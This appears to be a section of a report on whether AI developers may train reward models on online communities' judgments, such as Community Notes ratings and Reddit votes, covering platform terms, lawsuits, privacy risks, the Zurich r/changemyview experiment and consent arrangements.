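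The agreement defines X's content as any data that X makes available by authorised means, and anything derived from that data. This seems to cover ratings and bridging scores as well as posts. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, state that outsiders who train models on note text break the terms.

The agreement doesn't define "foundation" or "frontier" model, so a developer might argue that a small reward model is neither. But Selvam and colleagues make no exception for small models, and the developer would still be using the reward model to train a large one. Academic teams, including Xing and colleagues, have trained models on note text, but this doesn't show that X would let a competitor do so. Without X's written permission, it is safer to run the open-source scoring code on ratings collected elsewhere.

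Permission would come with further conditions. Under X's *Developer Policy*, developers must describe their planned use in writing and get approval for any new use. If a user deletes a post, developers must delete their copy as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours of a request. Deleting a post from a training set is easy, but there is no simple way to remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

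### Reddit's licences and lawsuits

Reddit signed deals in 2024 to license its content to Google and OpenAI. Members own what they write, but by using the site they give Reddit a licence broad enough to allow such deals. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's "other revenue", which includes data licensing, grew 35% in a year to $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of total revenue.

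In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of using bots to copy posts to train Claude. The five claims, which include breach of contract, rely on California law, not copyright. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, but in March 2026 a federal judge sent it back to a state court in San Francisco. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, stresses that the ruling decides only which court hears the case. The judge's order describes Anthropic as bound by Reddit's user agreement, but it relies on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer on the merits.

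If Reddit's contract claim succeeds, its terms could restrict the use of community judgments even where copyright doesn't. Copyright generally protects expression, not bare facts, so it may do little to protect a vote total or the fact that a moderator removed a comment. Fair use, which helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence against copyright claims but not contract claims.

Reddit brought a second case in October 2025 against the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping companies, including SerpApi. It alleges that they wrongly obtained Reddit posts from Google's search results, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). A federal judge in Manhattan let most of the suit proceed in the summer of 2026 (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

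Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) argues that the suit against Perplexity is more than another dispute over AI training data. Reddit's licences also put researchers at a disadvantage, since Google can afford one more easily than a university team that wants to study political argument. Access may soon get harder, because Reddit planned to start testing a login-only mode in the last quarter of 2026. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, says one reason is to keep out AI scrapers.

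### Records that outsiders can't see

Some of the most useful judgments are private, so a developer would have to ask whoever holds them.

| Record | Who could release it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes text and ratings | X, which already publishes them | Terms forbid training large models |
| Reddit comments and vote totals | Reddit | A developer needs a licence |
| Individual Reddit votes | Reddit | Reddit publishes only totals |
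| Reasons for Reddit removals | Moderators or Reddit | Most logs are private, and many removals have no stated reason |
| Volunteer votes and rejected nominations on The Motte | The forum's administrators | The forum doesn't publish them |

Replacing usernames with codes may not protect people on a small forum. If each vote has three options, five votes can form 243 patterns. Someone who knows how a friend voted on five comments could probably find that friend among 100 volunteers, then look up all their other votes. A forum could reduce this risk by giving the developer only the combined result for each comment, but the developer could not then calculate bridging scores.

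### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a study on r/changemyview without asking the community first. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments to see whether AI could change people's minds. They didn't tell members, although the subreddit's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used a model to infer posters' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and tailored the arguments accordingly.

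The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it. In April 2025, the moderators told members, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews of such studies.

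The Zurich team posted AI comments in a community, which is different from training a model on members' existing judgments. But the experiment also affects training data. A draft of the results reported that the AI comments won deltas several times as often as people's comments. A developer who trains on deltas from those months could therefore be using invented life stories that members rewarded because they believed them.

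### Communities as partners

Zent and colleagues mention the Zurich experiment as an example of researchers putting their own goals above a community's values. Their case for treating communities as partners rests on three foundations:

- *Community artifacts as proxies for consultation.* Researchers begin with the rules, guides and wikis that members have already negotiated, so that they don't use up volunteers' time on basic questions.
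- *Situated deliberation as feedback.* Members discuss a model's outputs in the community's own discussion threads, with the organisers' approval.
- *Collective meaning cascades.* Working with a model can change members' view of what counts as good. They update their guides accordingly, and researchers use the new guides to update the model.

They illustrate this with an imaginary model that judges arguments on r/changemyview. Researchers start from the subreddit's wiki, then find that the model's judgments don't match past deltas. The wiki may be out of date, the deltas may reflect bias, or members may be adapting to their audience in ways nobody has written down. The researchers show members examples of each and let them decide what to change.

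This could improve the labels as well as treat members more fairly. A developer who sees only the deltas can't tell which explanation is right, and might train a model to copy the bias. However, the example is hypothetical, and the model in it would serve the community that helped build it. Members have less reason to spend time improving a chatbot for a company's customers.

Zent and colleagues answer four objections. They reply to the claim that online communities are a niche concern for AI by arguing that models already rely on them. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange made up about 6.5% of the pre-training data for the original Llama. Another objection is that developers can't easily combine lessons from many communities in one general model. Zent and colleagues concede that this problem is unsolved, since one community might write principles while another supplies examples.

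They also largely accept the objection that deliberation can amplify organisers and active members while leaving out people who mostly read. The last objection is that researchers can use talk of partnership as an excuse not to pay participants. They agree that participation is work and say researchers should pay for it when appropriate. They would also offer members incentives to use what they learn to improve the community's shared resources.

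It's harder to decide who can give permission. Zent and colleagues say that research guidelines on r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView set out permissions for data scraping and effectively encode consent. That may be enough for an academic study of public comments, but it's a weak basis for commercial training, because moderators can write these guidelines without most members reading them.

### What members object to

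There is little direct evidence on whether members would let developers train on their judgments. Some communities have banned surveys because they were tired of researchers, and Zent and colleagues insist that a community be able to decline. Other communities are keen to learn about themselves, such as r/AskHistorians, which works with Cornell University on surveys of why people take part.

Moderators on The Motte asked members how to handle AI-written posts. The moderators agreed that such posts should be labeled and that the poster was responsible for the content, but they disagreed about whether to allow the posts in full or only as links. Some members said that pasting in a chatbot's reply showed that a person hadn't engaged with the argument. Another said that ten people would test an idea in more ways than ten copies of one model's answer. One dissenter dismissed such reactions as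 an arbitrary preference.

These members were discussing AI on their own forum, and some of them might be happy for a chatbot elsewhere to learn from the forum's standards. But members also said that a long post used to be a sign of effort, and that AI makes this sign unreliable. A model trained on the forum's quality nominations would get better at producing posts that look like award winners, which could make the problem worse. A developer who asks for the nominations should tell members about this risk.

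### How knowing about training could change the votes

People sometimes withdraw their work when they dislike how a company uses it. After Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. If even a few very active raters withdrew their ratings from Community Notes, thousands of notes could lose their "helpful" label, as happened when Nudo and colleagues removed ten raters.

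Other volunteers might stay but vote differently. A reviewer on The Motte who usually decides what is acceptable on that forum may start asking which side a popular chatbot should favour. Some might judge more carefully because more depends on their votes. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

A forum could run an experiment to test whether telling members that a developer will receive their votes changes how they vote or whether they continue. Volunteers would agree in advance that their votes might go either to the moderators alone or to a developer as well. The forum would then assign them at random, tell them which group they were in, and have both groups judge the same comments. If the groups voted alike and equally many people continued, telling members would probably do little harm. But small forums may not have enough volunteers, since each group would need about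 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who continue.

Asking permission to use old votes avoids part of the problem, because people cast them before they knew about the training. It can still create a selection effect. Suppose 80 of 100 reviewers in one camp agree, but only 40 of 100 in the other. If the 60 who refused were stricter than the 40 who agreed, giving the 40 more weight can't replace the missing judgments. With members' approval, the forum could compare the average ratings of those who agreed and those who refused, and give the developer only the difference.

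### What a fair agreement would include

Members first need a plain explanation of who will train which model and whether it is commercial. Princeton University's *Part II*, a consent form for research on Community Notes, is a useful template for asking people individually. It explains the study's purpose and states that taking part is voluntary. Participants must be able to download their data from X. According to Princeton University, the ratings file lists each note, the contributor's verdict, the time and any reasons they selected.

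A developer could ask contributors to donate such files, but should request only the ones about notes, because the full download can also include the age, location and interests that advertisers used to target the person. Contributors can't waive X's terms for the notes and posts that other people wrote, so the developer would still need X's permission.

Members should also have a say in how a developer uses their judgments. For example, a forum might allow a developer to test a political grader on its moderation records but not to train a chatbot that imitates its members. The developer should need new approval before moving from one use to the other. Approval by a vote of members would be more legitimate than approval by moderators alone, though individuals should still be able to withhold their own judgments.

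A developer that offers members a right to withdraw can promise to remove their judgments from the dataset and leave them out of every later training run, but not to remove their influence from a model already in use. It should therefore tell members the date after which withdrawal affects only future models.

Deciding what users should get in return is harder. If Reddit had shared all its "other revenue" for the third quarter of 2026 among its 130 million daily users, each would have received about 37 cents. Paying for each vote could also attract people who vote carelessly for the money, and X's *Developer Policy* says that services shouldn't pay people to take actions on X. Paying for separate rating sessions outside the platform would avoid conflict with that policy.

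The reward model may be the most useful thing a developer can give a small forum in return for its data. Moderators could use it to find comments that need attention, and members could see where its scores don't match their standards. The developer could also pay the forum's hosting costs. A forum that depends on this money would find it harder to refuse the next request, so the agreement should guarantee the funding for a fixed period even if members withdraw their data.
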